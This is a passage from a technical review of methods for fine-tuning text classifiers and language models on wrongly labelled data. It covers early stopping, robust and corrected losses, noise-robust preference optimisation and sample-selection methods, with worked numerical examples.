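| AG News, 70% | 43.8% | 85.5% |
| IMDB, 40% | 65.1% | 85.9% |

With clean labels, BERT scored about 94% on both datasets. On AG News at 40% noise, stopping early therefore recovered most of the loss.

A weak baseline can make a remedy look much better than it is. On IMDB at 40% noise, the best of the four remedies that Zhu and colleagues tested scored 89.4%, which is 24 points better than plain fine-tuning to the end but only 3.5 points better than plain fine-tuning with early stopping. The plain BERT baseline in the NoiseAL experiments scored 64.9% under the same nominal conditions, close to the score for fine-tuning to the end, so it had probably also memorised many wrong labels.

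#### Knowing when to stop

Noisy held-out labels can show when to stop training. Toner and Storkey (2024) explain why this works under symmetric noise in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*. Suppose a model has true error rate R on a task with c classes, and the held-out labels have noise rate η.

- A correct prediction looks wrong with probability η.
- A wrong prediction looks right with probability η/(c − 1), when the flipped label happens to match it.

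The measured error is therefore (1 − R)η + R(1 − η/(c − 1)), which simplifies to

η + R(1 − cη/(c − 1)).

As long as the bracket is positive, the model with the lowest measured error also has the lowest true error. The bracket reaches zero at η = (c − 1)/c. Above that same noise rate, the true class is no longer the most common label.

However, noise shrinks the measured differences between models. On AG News at 40% noise, the bracket is 0.47, so the 7.9-point gap in the table would appear as 3.7 points on noisy held-out data. At 70% noise, the bracket is 0.07, so a 41.7-point gap would appear as 2.8 points. Zhu and colleagues had 12,000 held-out articles, enough to detect such a gap, but with 200 examples each measured accuracy would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. Even with their large set, using noisy held-out labels instead of clean ones lowered accuracy by 0.1 points at 40%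 noise and 2.0 points at 70%.

Toner and Storkey also proved that no other kind of noise gives this guarantee for every dataset and set of models. With 42% pair-flip noise in the held-out data, they chose a decision tree 18 points less accurate than the best one. Noisy held-out labels worked better for neural networks, doing about as well as clean ones in 93% of cases across ten noisy image datasets and six loss functions. However, stopping early failed to beat training to the end in a quarter of cases.

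Holding out data also leaves less for training. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, avoid this with Label Wave, which counts after each epoch how many training examples have changed their predicted class, smooths the counts over several epochs, and stops training at the first minimum. The idea is that predictions settle while the model learns the common pattern and become unstable again when it starts fitting wrong labels. An image classifier trained with 40% symmetric noise reached 81.6% accuracy this way, compared with 80.3% with 5% of the data held out and 77.4% with 30% held out. Their tests included one text dataset but no fine-tuning of language models. A three-epoch run would give only two counts, so a developer would have to count more than once per epoch.

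Tänzer and colleagues found that BERT reaches a plateau before memorisation, which makes it easier to choose when to stop training, because any point on the plateau is good enough. With 30% noise, the loss in validation performance during the plateau was only 0.9%. The plateau gets shorter as noise rises, so noisier data leaves less room for error in choosing when to stop.

Early stopping depends on the model learning the right pattern before it fits the wrong labels. When Zhu and colleagues trained BERT on Hausa news headlines labelled by keyword rules, it scored 47.0% with or without early stopping.

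## Changing the loss so that wrong labels count for less

Early stopping limits how long a model trains on wrong labels. Another option is to change the loss so that each wrong label has less effect on the model's weights.

### Losses with a constant sum

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, found a simple condition under which symmetric noise does not change which model is best. Let L(k) be the loss on an example if its label is k. The condition is that the sum over all K labels, L(1) + L(2) + … + L(K), equals a constant C whatever the model predicts.

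Suppose an example's true class is i and the noise rate is ε. Under the symmetric flip rule, the expected loss on the noisy label is

(1 − ε)L(i) + ε/(K − 1) × (the sum of L(k) over the wrong classes).

Because all K losses add up to C, the sum over the wrong classes is C − L(i). Substituting this gives

(1 − εK/(K − 1)) L(i) + εC/(K − 1).

The expected noisy loss is therefore the clean loss multiplied by a fixed factor, plus a constant. When ε < (K − 1)/K, that factor is positive, so the model with the lowest clean loss also has the lowest expected noisy loss. The same factor appeared in the formula for early stopping on noisy held-out labels, because the error rate is also a loss whose sum over all K labels is constant.

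Mean absolute error meets the condition. It adds up the gaps between the predicted probabilities and the label (1 for the labelled class, 0 for the rest), which comes to 2(1 − p) when the labelled class has probability p. With four classes, the losses for the four possible labels always sum to 6. With cross-entropy, the sum depends on the prediction. It is 13.8 when the model gives sports 97% and each other topic 1%, but only 5.5 when the model gives every topic 25%, so scattered wrong labels favour less confident predictions. With 30% symmetric noise, cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives sports 70%, while mean absolute error is lowest at 100%.

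The result concerns an average over unlimited data. On a finite training set, a model that memorises every wrong label has a mean absolute error of zero, which is lower than the error of a model that gets every article right. The theorem doesn't rule out memorisation, so any protection has to come from how training proceeds.

The derivation also assumes the same noise rate for every example. Ghosh and colleagues relax this in two ways, but both require a model that could reach zero loss on clean data, which is unlikely for text where some articles fit two topics. The first extension lets the noise rate vary between examples if the wrong labels are still spread evenly over the other classes. If the best possible clean loss is above zero, this guarantee weakens to a bound. With four classes and a noise rate of up to 60% on the worst examples, for instance, the clean loss can be up to five times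 the best possible. The second extension allows asymmetric noise if each class keeps more of its labels than it loses to any single other class.

Ghosh and colleagues tested small text networks that they trained from scratch. On a 20-topic newsgroup dataset with 60% symmetric noise, networks trained with mean absolute error scored 73.2%, compared with 64.4% for cross-entropy. Under asymmetric noise, the scores were 67.7% and 56.3%. With clean labels, networks trained with mean absolute error scored slightly lower than those trained with cross-entropy on this dataset and about four points lower on RCV1, a larger collection of news stories.

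### One contradicted article under four losses

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed a compromise loss, (1 − p^q)/q. It approaches cross-entropy as q nears 0 and is proportional to mean absolute error at q = 1.

*Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) introduces reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the prediction and the label in the cross-entropy formula. The swapped formula contains the logarithm of zero for every class other than the label, so Wang and colleagues replace that logarithm with a negative constant A. The loss becomes −A(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to the label. This is mean absolute error multiplied by −A/2.

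The table shows the push each of these losses puts on the logit of the labelled class for the earlier news article, which the model is 97% sure is about sports.

| Loss | Loss if labelled business (wrong) | Push if labelled business | Push if labelled sports (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.61 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.98 | 0.020 | 0.058 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 1.37 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
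| Reverse cross-entropy, A = −4 | 3.96 | 0.040 | 0.116 |

Under cross-entropy, the gradient from the wrong label is 33 times as large as the gradient from the right one. The ratio falls to 1.3 under generalised cross-entropy and to a third under mean absolute error.

Mean absolute error also slows learning. Its push is 2p times that of cross-entropy, so it is also tiny when the label is right but the model hasn't learned the class yet. A model that starts by giving 77 kinds of bank query equal probability gets 2/77 of the cross-entropy push (about 2.6%). A higher learning rate can make up for a small push overall, but the model still learns the hardest examples more slowly than the easy ones.

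Zhang and Sabuncu trained image classifiers on correctly labelled pictures in 100 classes. With mean absolute error as the loss, accuracy reached at most 38.3% in 2,000 epochs, while with cross-entropy it reached 39.9% after seven. Slow learning should be less of a problem for a pre-trained language model if it already gives the right answer a fair probability before fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues also found that training with reverse cross-entropy alone was slow, even after they scaled up the loss, so they added some ordinary cross-entropy. They tested the mixture on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten classes, and on Clothing1M, a million pictures from shops, about 38% of them wrongly labelled.

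| Data and noise | Cross-entropy | Generalised | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric | 66.6% | 75.2% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 78.5% | 75.3% | 80.6% |
| Clothing1M, real errors | 68.8% | 69.8% | 71.0% |

The mixture gained 13.5 points under symmetric noise, which the theory covers, and only about two points in the other rows. The synthetic results depended on tuning. The weight on cross-entropy was 0.1 for ten classes and 6 for 100 classes, and the team changed the weights again for 40% asymmetric noise. A developer who doesn't know the type of noise would need trusted examples to find such settings.

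It is easy to make a loss sum to a constant over all labels. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) explains that dividing any positive loss by its sum over all labels is enough, and *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives another general recipe. Getting a model to learn quickly with the resulting loss is harder. *NLKI* (2025), which fine-tunes small models to answer questions about pictures, switches to a robust loss only after the early part of training. In NoiseAL, Yuan and colleagues use reverse cross-entropy only for examples that a large language model has relabelled, since some of the new labels will still be wrong.

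### Correcting with a transition matrix

A developer who knows which classes get mislabeled as which others can correct the loss for those errors, as well as reducing the influence of surprising labels. In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) proposed two such corrections, which use the transition matrix T.

Forward correction adds the noise to the prediction. The model predicts the true class, T converts this into a prediction of the noisy label, and cross-entropy compares the result with the label in the data. Suppose the noise is 30% pair-flip, which turns sports into business. For the article above, the predicted probability of the label "business" is

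0.3 × 0.97 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.298.

The loss falls from 4.61 to 1.21, and the push towards business falls from 0.99 to 0.013. The label even pushes the sports logit up slightly, because most articles that look like this one and are labelled "business" are sports articles.

Backward correction changes the loss. It combines the losses for all possible labels, using weights from the inverse of T. With two classes and 30% symmetric noise, the corrected loss is

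1.75 × L(given label) − 0.75 × L(other label).

The backward-corrected loss, averaged over the noise, equals the clean loss for every model. Forward correction guarantees only that the best model is the same as under the clean loss.

Even so, forward correction usually worked better in Patrini and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is the negative term in the backward loss. In this example, the loss is −3.44 when the model gives the label in the data a probability of 99%, and it falls without limit as that probability approaches 100%. *SIGUA* (2018) links these negative losses to overfitting in flexible networks. *Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier?* (2025) adds that forward correction avoids the numerical instability of inverting the matrix.

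#### Estimating the matrix

Patrini and colleagues estimate T from the noisy data alone:

1. Train an ordinary network on the noisy labels.
2. For each class, find the example that the network most confidently assigns to that class.
3. Treat this example as a certain member of the class, and use the network's predicted probabilities for it as that class's row of T.
4. Train again with the corrected loss.

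The method assumes that every class has such a clear example, that the network predicts the noisy labels accurately and that the noise depends only on the true class. The harm from a poor estimate varies widely. In the table, the IMDB noise flips 40% of the labels in one class and 5% in the other. The CIFAR-10 noise flips labels in only some classes, while the CIFAR-100 noise changes 60% of the labels in every class to that of a similar class.

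| Data | Cross-entropy | Forward, true matrix | Forward, estimated matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, LSTM | 71.4% | 84.7% | 84.2% |
| IMDB, simpler network | 58.1% | 80.9% | 73.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% flips | 53.6% | 87.6% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% flips | 17.1% | 68.4% | 15.9% |

On CIFAR-100, using the true noise matrix brought accuracy close to the 68.5% that cross-entropy reached on clean labels. The 50% limit for pair-flip noise applies to a model that must guess which label is right, but a model with the true matrix can treat a majority of "business" labels as evidence that the topic is sports.

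The estimated matrix did not help there. This may be partly because the procedure picks examples from the wrong class when more than half the labels flip. If 60% of sports articles carry the label "business" and only 40% of business articles keep it, the articles most likely to have that label are sports articles. The procedure then uses them as typical business articles when it estimates the matrix.

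Forward correction reduces the incentive to memorise wrong labels but doesn't remove it, even when the matrix is perfect. Zhang and Sabuncu point out that if most examples in each class keep their correct label, a network with enough capacity can still lower the forward loss by memorising. In the news example, switching the prediction for the article from sports to business would cut the loss from 1.21 to 0.36.

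On the real errors in Clothing1M, forward correction scored 69.8%, compared with 68.9% for cross-entropy. Patrini and colleagues computed the matrix from 50,000 pictures that had both a noisy and a clean label. Training on only those clean labels scored 75.2%, and forward correction followed by training on them scored 80.4%. They didn't test cross-entropy followed by the same clean training, so it is unclear how much the correction contributed to the 80.4%.

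### Flipped preferences

Many developers also fine-tune language models on preference data, in which each example has a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. A wrong label marks the worse answer as better. This is label noise with two classes, so backward correction applies directly.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the labelled preference:

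p = σ(β × [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))]).

Here w is the answer labelled better and l the other, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before this training, β sets the strength and σ squeezes the result between 0 and 1. The DPO loss is −log p. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct it for a known flip rate e:

[(1 − e)(−log p) − e(−log(1 − p))] / (1 − 2e).

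At a flip rate of 30%, the weights are 1.75 and −0.75, as in the two-class example above. On average, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean preferences.

The milder version, label-smoothed DPO, changes the minus between the two terms to a plus and drops the division. It treats each label as right with probability 1 − e, so training pushes the other way once the model's confidence in the label exceeds that. But the flipped labels already make the data uncertain, and smoothing adds to this. If the model can't tell flipped pairs from the rest, and one answer is always truly better, it settles at a probability of 1 − 2e(1 − e) for the better answer, compared with 1 − e under plain DPO.

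| Flip rate | Factor 1/(1 − 2e) | Data needed, relative to clean | Label-smoothed DPO settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.6 times | 82% |
| 30% | 2.5 | 6.3 times | 58% |
| 40% | 5 | 25 times | 52% |
| 45% | 10 | 100 times | 50.5% |
| 49% | 50 | 2,500 times | 50.02% |

The factor grows without limit as the flip rate approaches 50%, where the labels contain no information. It only rescales the loss, so it doesn't move the minimum. However, Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on the error grows by the same factor, and the data needed to keep the error down grows with the square of the factor.

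The corrected loss relies on large pushes that cancel out. Suppose the flip rate is 40% and the model already agrees with a label at p = 0.9. The push towards that label is 0.1 under plain DPO, 2.1 under the corrected loss and −0.3 under the smoothed one. The corrected loss pushes just as strongly on flipped pairs, in the wrong direction. Over many pairs, these pushes average out to the push that clean labels would give, but a model that sees the same few pairs repeatedly can memorise the flipped ones. Like other backward corrections, this loss can also decrease without limit.

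Chowdhury and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 preference pairs with 40% flipped. The corrected loss gave a mean reward of 0.99, the same as training on clean data, while plain DPO scored 0.88 and the smoothed loss 0.83. The task favoured the correction, because the team knew the flip rate and had removed pairs whose two reviews were close in sentiment, which people would be most likely to mislabel. The smoothed loss did better than no correction when the team used it to train a separate reward model for reinforcement learning, scoring 0.87 compared with 0.78. The corrected loss scored 0.94 in that test.

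For real data, Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing e by cross-validation. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, object to using one flip rate for every pair, since annotators are more likely to make mistakes on some pairs than on others. Their loss is a forward correction with a separate rate for each pair:

−log((1 − eₓ)p + eₓ(1 − p)).

A small classifier estimates eₓ from the lengths of the answers, how probable they are under the model and the gap between the model's scores for them. A pair with an estimated rate of 50% has no effect on training, and above 50% training favors the answer labeled worse. This method doesn't assume a uniform rate, but its correction depends partly on the model's own probabilities and scores. If the model is confidently wrong about a kind of answer, the classifier could discount labels that would have corrected the error.

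### REALM and the reliability of each annotator

A matrix for the whole dataset treats careful and careless annotators alike. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, use the identity of the person who gave each label. The method gives annotator i a reliability βᵢ between 0 and 1 and models the probability that this person gives label y as

βᵢ × (the model's probability for y) + (1 − βᵢ)/K.

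The annotator either follows the model's distribution or guesses uniformly among the K labels. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the observed label's probability and learns the annotators' reliabilities along with the model, without any trusted labels. The "business" label on the sports article pushes with a force of 0.26 if its annotator has a reliability of 0.9, but only 0.004 if the reliability is 0.1.

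The main tests used Flan-T5 models with 250 million and 780 million parameters, and labels from real crowd workers. The table gives results for the smaller model with one label per text.

| Data | Plain fine-tuning | REALM |
|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks on Wikipedia | 84.7% | 92.4% |
| Toxicity on Wikipedia | 63.7% | 67.8% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 84.2% | 87.0% |
| Emotions on Reddit | 62.1% | 62.5% |

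The emotion labels came from trained raters of similar quality, so REALM had little variation in rater quality to exploit. With several labels kept per text, REALM still beat the best alternative on the other three datasets, but by an average of only 1.6 points. One strong alternative was Dawid–Skene, a much older method that estimates each annotator's pattern of errors and combines the labels before training.

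These errors are real, but the groups of annotators are unusual because Ghiasvand and colleagues kept only those who agreed most and least with the trusted labels, for example 150 of each for personal attacks. An ordinary crowd has more annotators with middling agreement, who are harder to tell apart.

#### What the simulated tests add

Ghiasvand and colleagues also simulated three annotators on five multiple-choice datasets. In the hardest setting, one annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two 10% of the time, so about 63% of the labels were wrong. With errors spread evenly over the wrong options, REALM beat plain fine-tuning by an average of 6.6 points for the small model, 10.5 for the medium and 17.3 for the large. They conclude that the gains grow with model size.

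Most of that growth comes from one dataset, PIQA, whose questions have only two options, so at 63% noise the wrong answer is the more common label. The large model learned to answer wrongly under plain fine-tuning and scored 26.3%, while with REALM it scored 76.5%, a gain of 50 points. Without PIQA, the average gains are still substantial, at 8.0, 8.3 and 9.0 points, but barely depend on model size.

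Another test gave each annotator a fixed pattern of errors, which violates REALM's assumption of random guessing. The published rule shifts the correct option by a set number of places that differs between annotators. With two or three options, one annotator's shift wraps around to the correct answer, so that annotator never makes a mistake. This explains why plain fine-tuning got identical PIQA scores for all three mixes of annotators, and it may also explain why plain fine-tuning often beat REALM on the three-option PubMedQA in this test. The datasets with four or five options are a fairer test, and there the large model gained 2 to 10 points in the hardest setting.

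REALM's formula cannot describe an annotator who does worse than chance, because the lowest reliability, zero, means uniform guessing. The simulated annotators who were right only 10% of the time did worse than chance, and REALM mostly ignored them. With two options, reversing their answers would have given 90% accuracy. Ghiasvand and colleagues acknowledge that reliability is hard to estimate with two options and that each annotator has a single score for all inputs, although a version for several tasks learns one score per task.

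### When the target is a written answer

Written answers have no fixed set of classes, so a developer using these losses has to choose whether to apply them to the whole answer or to each token.

Applying mean absolute error to the whole answer would stop almost all learning. If the model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. The gradient shrinks in proportion to this probability, whether the answer is right or wrong.

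Token-level losses can reduce the weight of a wrong word without discounting the whole answer. Suppose an answer names the wrong drug but is otherwise sensible. If the drug name has a probability of 0.01, generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7 reduces its weight to about 4% of the usual value and barely changes the weight of the likely words around it. This works well for an isolated error, but an unusual correct term loses just as much weight, as would happen to "truncated icosahedron" in Diao and colleagues' maths data. If the whole answer follows from an early mistake, the later tokens can also be likely given the earlier ones, so the loss leaves them at nearly full weight.

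The guarantee for symmetric noise doesn't help much here either. It assumes that a wrong token is equally likely to be any other token in the vocabulary, but a person who names the wrong drug usually picks another drug. A transition matrix could describe such confusions, but for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it would have 10 billion entries, and the right value for each entry would still depend on the sentence. REALM has a similar problem, because it isn't obvious what uniform guessing would mean for free text.

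Preference data largely avoids these difficulties. The label only records which of two answers is better, however long they are, so a single flip rate can describe the noise. Some corrections for wrong rewards in reinforcement learning also rely on the label having only two possible values.

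## Picking out the clean examples during training

A robust loss still trains on wrong labels, only more gently. Sample selection tries to find them instead, using the tendency of models to fit correct labels first. Most methods follow these steps:

1. Warm up by training briefly on all the data.
2. Record each example's loss, or the probability the model gives its label.
3. Split the data into probably clean and probably wrong examples.
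4. Train on the clean ones. Drop the others, give them less weight, or remove their labels and keep only the inputs.
5. Return to step 2 every epoch or every batch, because the losses change as the model learns.

The warm-up has to be long enough for the model to learn the common pattern but end before it memorises the wrong labels. *DivideMix* uses 10 epochs for pictures in ten classes and 30 for pictures in 100 classes, but one for Clothing1M, where the network is already pre-trained. Pre-trained language models probably need little warm-up too.

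Dropping suspect examples is simple, but at high noise rates it throws away many useful inputs. DivideMix keeps these inputs and trains on new labels predicted by its networks. It also softens the labels it treats as clean. If a label is correct with estimated probability w, the training target becomes w times the given label plus (1 − w) times the model's own prediction. *SelfMix* (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a method for text, also removes suspect labels and trains the model on its own predictions. *LANE*, a method for text with many similar classes, instead gives suspect examples less weight and accounts for how close the classes are in meaning.

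### Fitting two bell curves to the losses

A fixed cut-off is hard to choose because all the losses fall during training. DivideMix therefore fits a Gaussian mixture to the losses. Like CleaR, it uses two bell curves, one for correct labels and one for wrong ones. The fitting procedure requires no information about which labels are wrong. It starts with a guess at the two curves and calculates how likely each example is to belong to each. It then refits the curves using those probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps until the curves stop changing.

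The probability that an example with loss ℓ has a correct label is

w = a₁N₁(ℓ) / (a₁N₁(ℓ) + a₂N₂(ℓ)),

where a₁ and a₂ are the shares of examples under the low-loss and high-loss curves, and N₁(ℓ) and N₂(ℓ) are the heights of those curves at ℓ.

Suppose the low-loss curve holds 70% of the articles, with a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the high-loss curve holds 30%, with a mean of 2.30 and a standard deviation of 0.6. If the model gives an article's label a probability of 30%, the loss is 1.20. The curves have heights of 0.026 and 0.124 there, so

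w = 0.7 × 0.026 / (0.7 × 0.026 + 0.3 × 0.124) = 0.33.

DivideMix usually requires w to be at least 0.5, so it would treat this label as suspect. If the loss were 1.00, w would be 0.83 and the label would pass.

A mixture of two curves always produces two groups. If every label is correct, it separates easy examples from hard ones. *MANTRA* (Zhao, Fard and Wu, 2025) chooses the number of curves that gives the lowest value of −2 ln L + k ln n, where L is the likelihood of the losses under the fitted curves, k is the number of parameters and n is the number of examples. With 700 examples, the size of one of the paper's training sets, a second curve must raise ln L by about 9.8 to offset its three extra parameters. If the losses are skewed, a second curve could still pass that test even when every label is correct.

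Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned five code models with 5%, 10% or 15% of the labels corrupted, and dropped examples only if they kept looking wrong over several epochs. They report that this helped all five models. But the losses on clean and wrong examples separated less clearly in StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5-Coder, two of the three large models, than in CodeLlama and the small models. This is a warning sign, because one of the two tasks used random tokens as wrong answers, which should be easy to spot.

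### Why two networks choose for each other

A network that selects its own training data tends to reinforce its mistakes. Suppose a sports article wrongly labelled "business" has a loss of 1.00. The mixture above gives the label an 83% chance of being correct, so the network trains on it. If training lowers the loss to 0.50, the same curves give the label a 99.7% chance of being correct.

*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) weakens this loop by training two networks side by side. In each batch, each network picks the examples on which its loss is lowest, and the other network trains on them. The two start from different random weights, so they tend to make different mistakes. When one network picks an example with a wrong label, the other trains on it, so the choice does not immediately reinforce the first network's mistake.

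The share of each batch that the networks keep in epoch T is

R(T) = 1 − ε × min(T/10, 1),

where ε is the noise rate. At 50% noise with batches of 128, each network picks 96 examples in epoch 5 and 64 from epoch 10 onwards. The schedule keeps most examples early, when the networks have not yet memorised errors, and becomes stricter as memorisation becomes more likely.

Han and colleagues compared co-teaching with self-paced MentorNet, in which a single network trains on the examples where its own loss is low. The table shows accuracy on handwritten digits, averaged over the last ten epochs.

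| Noise | Plain training | One network selects | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% pair-flip | 56.5% | 80.9% | 87.6% |
| 50% symmetric | 66.1% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| 20% symmetric | 94.1% | 96.7% | 97.3% |

Most of the gain comes from selection itself. The second network adds 6.7 points under heavy pair-flip noise but only about one point or less under symmetric noise. DivideMix also trains two networks that divide the data for each other. When only one network makes the final predictions, training it with the other instead of alone raises peak accuracy by 0.2 to 2.2 points, with the largest gain at a nominal noise rate of 90%.

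Han and colleagues also gave Co-teaching the true noise rate, an advantage developers rarely have. They suggest estimating the rate from validation data when it is unknown.

### Confident learning

Confident learning breaks the loop by judging each label with a model that never trained on it. It estimates a joint table, which gives the share of the data for every combination of given label and true label:

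1. Split the data into, say, five parts. Train on four and predict the fifth, until every example has a prediction from a model that did not see it.
2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over the examples that carry its label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Count an example as truly belonging to a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, use the most probable of those classes.
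4. Scale each row of counts up to the number of examples with that given label, then divide by the size of the dataset.

Here is an invented example with 200 articles.

| Given label | Counted as sports | Counted as business | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports (100 articles) | 72 | 8 | 20 |
| Business (100 articles) | 15 | 45 | 40 |

Scaling the rows to 100 gives 90 and 10 for the sports label, and 25 and 75 for the business label. So an estimated 5% of all the articles are business articles labelled "sports", and 12.5% are sports articles labelled "business", for an estimated noise rate of 17.5%. A developer can then remove the 25 "business" articles to which the model gives the highest probability of being sports, and the 10 "sports" articles to which it gives the highest probability of being business, and train once on the rest. The same table can also be used to estimate the transition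 matrix.

Separate thresholds for each class help with classes the model is generally less sure about. The main drawback is computing time, because five runs on 80% of the data take about as long as four ordinary fine-tuning runs, and that is before the final run.

### Detecting errors with pairs of LoRA adapters

DeLoRA, the method in *Weed Out, Then Harvest*, separates the detector from the final classifier. It adds two rank-32 LoRA adapters to a frozen Llama-3.1-8B model, one intended to memorise correct labels and the other wrong ones. A label counts as clean if its loss is lower with the "clean" adapter than with the "noisy" one, so the cut-off varies by example and nobody has to set it.

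At first, nothing tells the adapters which labels to learn. DeLoRA steers them with a penalty on how much their weights change between epochs:

tᵃ × (change in the clean adapter) + t⁻ᵇ × (change in the noisy adapter),

where t is the epoch and a and b are positive constants. The penalty on the clean adapter grows over time, so it learns mostly in the early epochs, when models tend to fit correct labels. The penalty on the noisy adapter shrinks, which leaves it free to absorb the errors that come later.

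After two epochs of warm-up, the detector also trains on examples of right and wrong labels. The wrong labels are random flips, and the right ones are dataset labels that GPT-4o also chooses when given only the text.

The printed formula for the probability that a label is clean has a sign error. When corrected, it simplifies to p₁/(p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the clean and noisy adapters assign to the label. If these are 0.9 and 0.3, the corrected formula gives a 75% chance that the label is clean, while the printed one gives 25%.

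The table shows how well three detectors did on Trec with 40% symmetric noise. Precision is the share of kept labels that are correct, and recall is the share of correct labels that the detector keeps. The last column can be calculated from precision and recall.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Wrong labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judges each label | 70.2% | 70.2% | 45% |
| Gaussian mixture on losses | 60.2% | 87.8% | 87% |
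| DeLoRA | 99.3% | 96.4% | 1% |

DeLoRA's result is excellent, but the mixture baseline kept correct and wrong labels at almost the same rate, so it did no better than random selection. Tänzer and colleagues had found most wrong labels by clustering BERT's losses, so this baseline may have been applied at the wrong point in training or poorly tuned.

The GPT-4o baseline also seems weak. GPT-4o classifies 71.4% of Trec's test questions correctly. If it does equally well on the training questions, keeping only the labels that match its answers would give a precision of about 95%, because a random wrong label would rarely match. Recall would be about 71%, so DeLoRA would still be ahead, but by less than in the table.

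Plain fine-tuning on this data reached 90.2% test accuracy. DeLoRA reached 94.3% when it dropped the suspect examples and 97.6% when GPT-4o relabelled them, close to the 98.6% from training on clean labels. On SST-5 with the same noise, DeLoRA scored 55.6% and training on clean labels scored 58.1%. GPT-4o scored 70.5% with no fine-tuning, so a developer who can use it may not need a fine-tuned model for a task like this.

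Steele's method, RACT, also compares two adapters, but gives them different ranks. The high-rank adapter can memorise errors that the low-rank one can't fit, so a label is suspect if its loss is much lower with the high-rank adapter. RACT therefore can't find errors until some memorisation has occurred, whereas small-loss selection works best before memorisation starts. RACT detected wrong labels in AG News with an F1 score of 91.1%, but it classified articles no better than plain LoRA. In a case like this, the list of errors may be more useful for repairing the dataset than for improving the model.

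### Measuring how far an example moves

Some detectors use a model's internal representations instead of its losses. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) tracks the distance between an example and its assigned label, which tends to be larger and more variable during training when the label is wrong. If the estimated noise rate is 30%, the method treats the 30% of examples with the largest and most variable distances as noisy.

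*Filtering before Tuning* (2026) applies a similar idea to code models. Mislabelled examples move significantly further through the model's feature space during fine-tuning than clean ones, plausibly because the model first places them with their true class and later has to move them to fit the wrong label. The method removes these examples and restarts fine-tuning on the rest, so that what the first model memorised doesn't carry over to the final one. Across 36 test settings that varied the model, dataset, noise type and noise rate, it outperformed five other methods both at finding wrong labels and at improving the fine-tuned model. Its developers call it RobustFT, but it is not the system of the same name that Luo and colleagues introduced in December 2024.

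### Hard examples, rare classes and plausible errors

A correctly labelled example can have a high loss because it is difficult. The article with a loss of 1.20 could be a correctly labelled sports story about a club's stock-market listing, and the mixture would still reject it. *SELF* (2019) filters the full original set of labels in every round, so a correct label removed early can return once the model has learned from similar but easier examples.

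Discarding correctly labeled examples by mistake matters most when noise is low. Suppose a filter removes 90% of wrongly labeled examples and 10% of correctly labeled ones. Out of 1,000 examples at 40% noise, it removes 360 wrong examples and 60 correct ones. At 5% noise, it removes 45 wrong examples and 95 correct ones, so about two-thirds of what it discards is good data.

Small-loss selection can remove almost all examples of a rare class. Early in training, a model's predictions may reflect little more than how common each class is. If 50% of articles are about sports and 5% about science, a correct "science" label then has a loss of 3.0, while a science article wrongly labelled "sports" has a loss of only 0.7. The filter therefore drops the correctly labelled article while keeping the mislabelled one, and the model gets little chance to learn what science articles look like. Frontiers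 Journals' *Robust Long-Tailed Learning Under Label Noise* (2026) describes this failure on data with a few large classes and many small ones. It proposes RoLT, which looks for errors within each class separately, using distances instead of losses.

Plausible errors are a problem because the model learns them quickly. When the DivideMix team trained on images with 40% asymmetric noise, most losses were close to zero by the end of the warm-up, and the mixture model could no longer separate clean examples from mislabelled ones. The team fixed this by penalising confident predictions during the warm-up, which spread the losses out again. In NoiseAL, Yuan and colleagues deal with shrinking losses by adding a threshold that moves with the model's confidence.

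Neither fix is enough if the errors follow a consistent rule, as misfiled products in AlleNoise may. If annotators usually file football-finance stories under business, the few that get the correct label have the highest losses, so small-loss selection removes them and keeps the errors. Confident learning has the same weakness, because the models that make its held-out predictions learn the annotators' rule from the other four-fifths of the data.

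## NoiseAL: small models filter and a large model relabels

Once a small classifier has learned its annotators' mistakes, its losses can't be used to find them, but a model trained on other data may still recognise them. NoiseAL, which Yuan and colleagues presented in August 2024, uses GPT-3.5 as that model. The method trains two text classifiers, BERT and a BiLSTM (a small recurrent network that reads text in both directions and has no pre-training). These classifiers pick out suspect examples, and GPT-3.5 relabels them.

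NoiseAL never fine-tunes GPT-3.5, so its results are about training a small classifier with a large model's help. They don't show how fine-tuning a large model on data with errors affects it.

### One training round

BERT and the BiLSTM first train on all the data for two epochs. Each of the next four epochs has these steps:

1. Record each classifier's confidence in the example's label, meaning the probability it gives that label.
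2. Compare both confidences with thresholds that move from epoch to epoch. If both are above their thresholds, the example joins the consistency set. If only one is, the example joins the discrepancy set.
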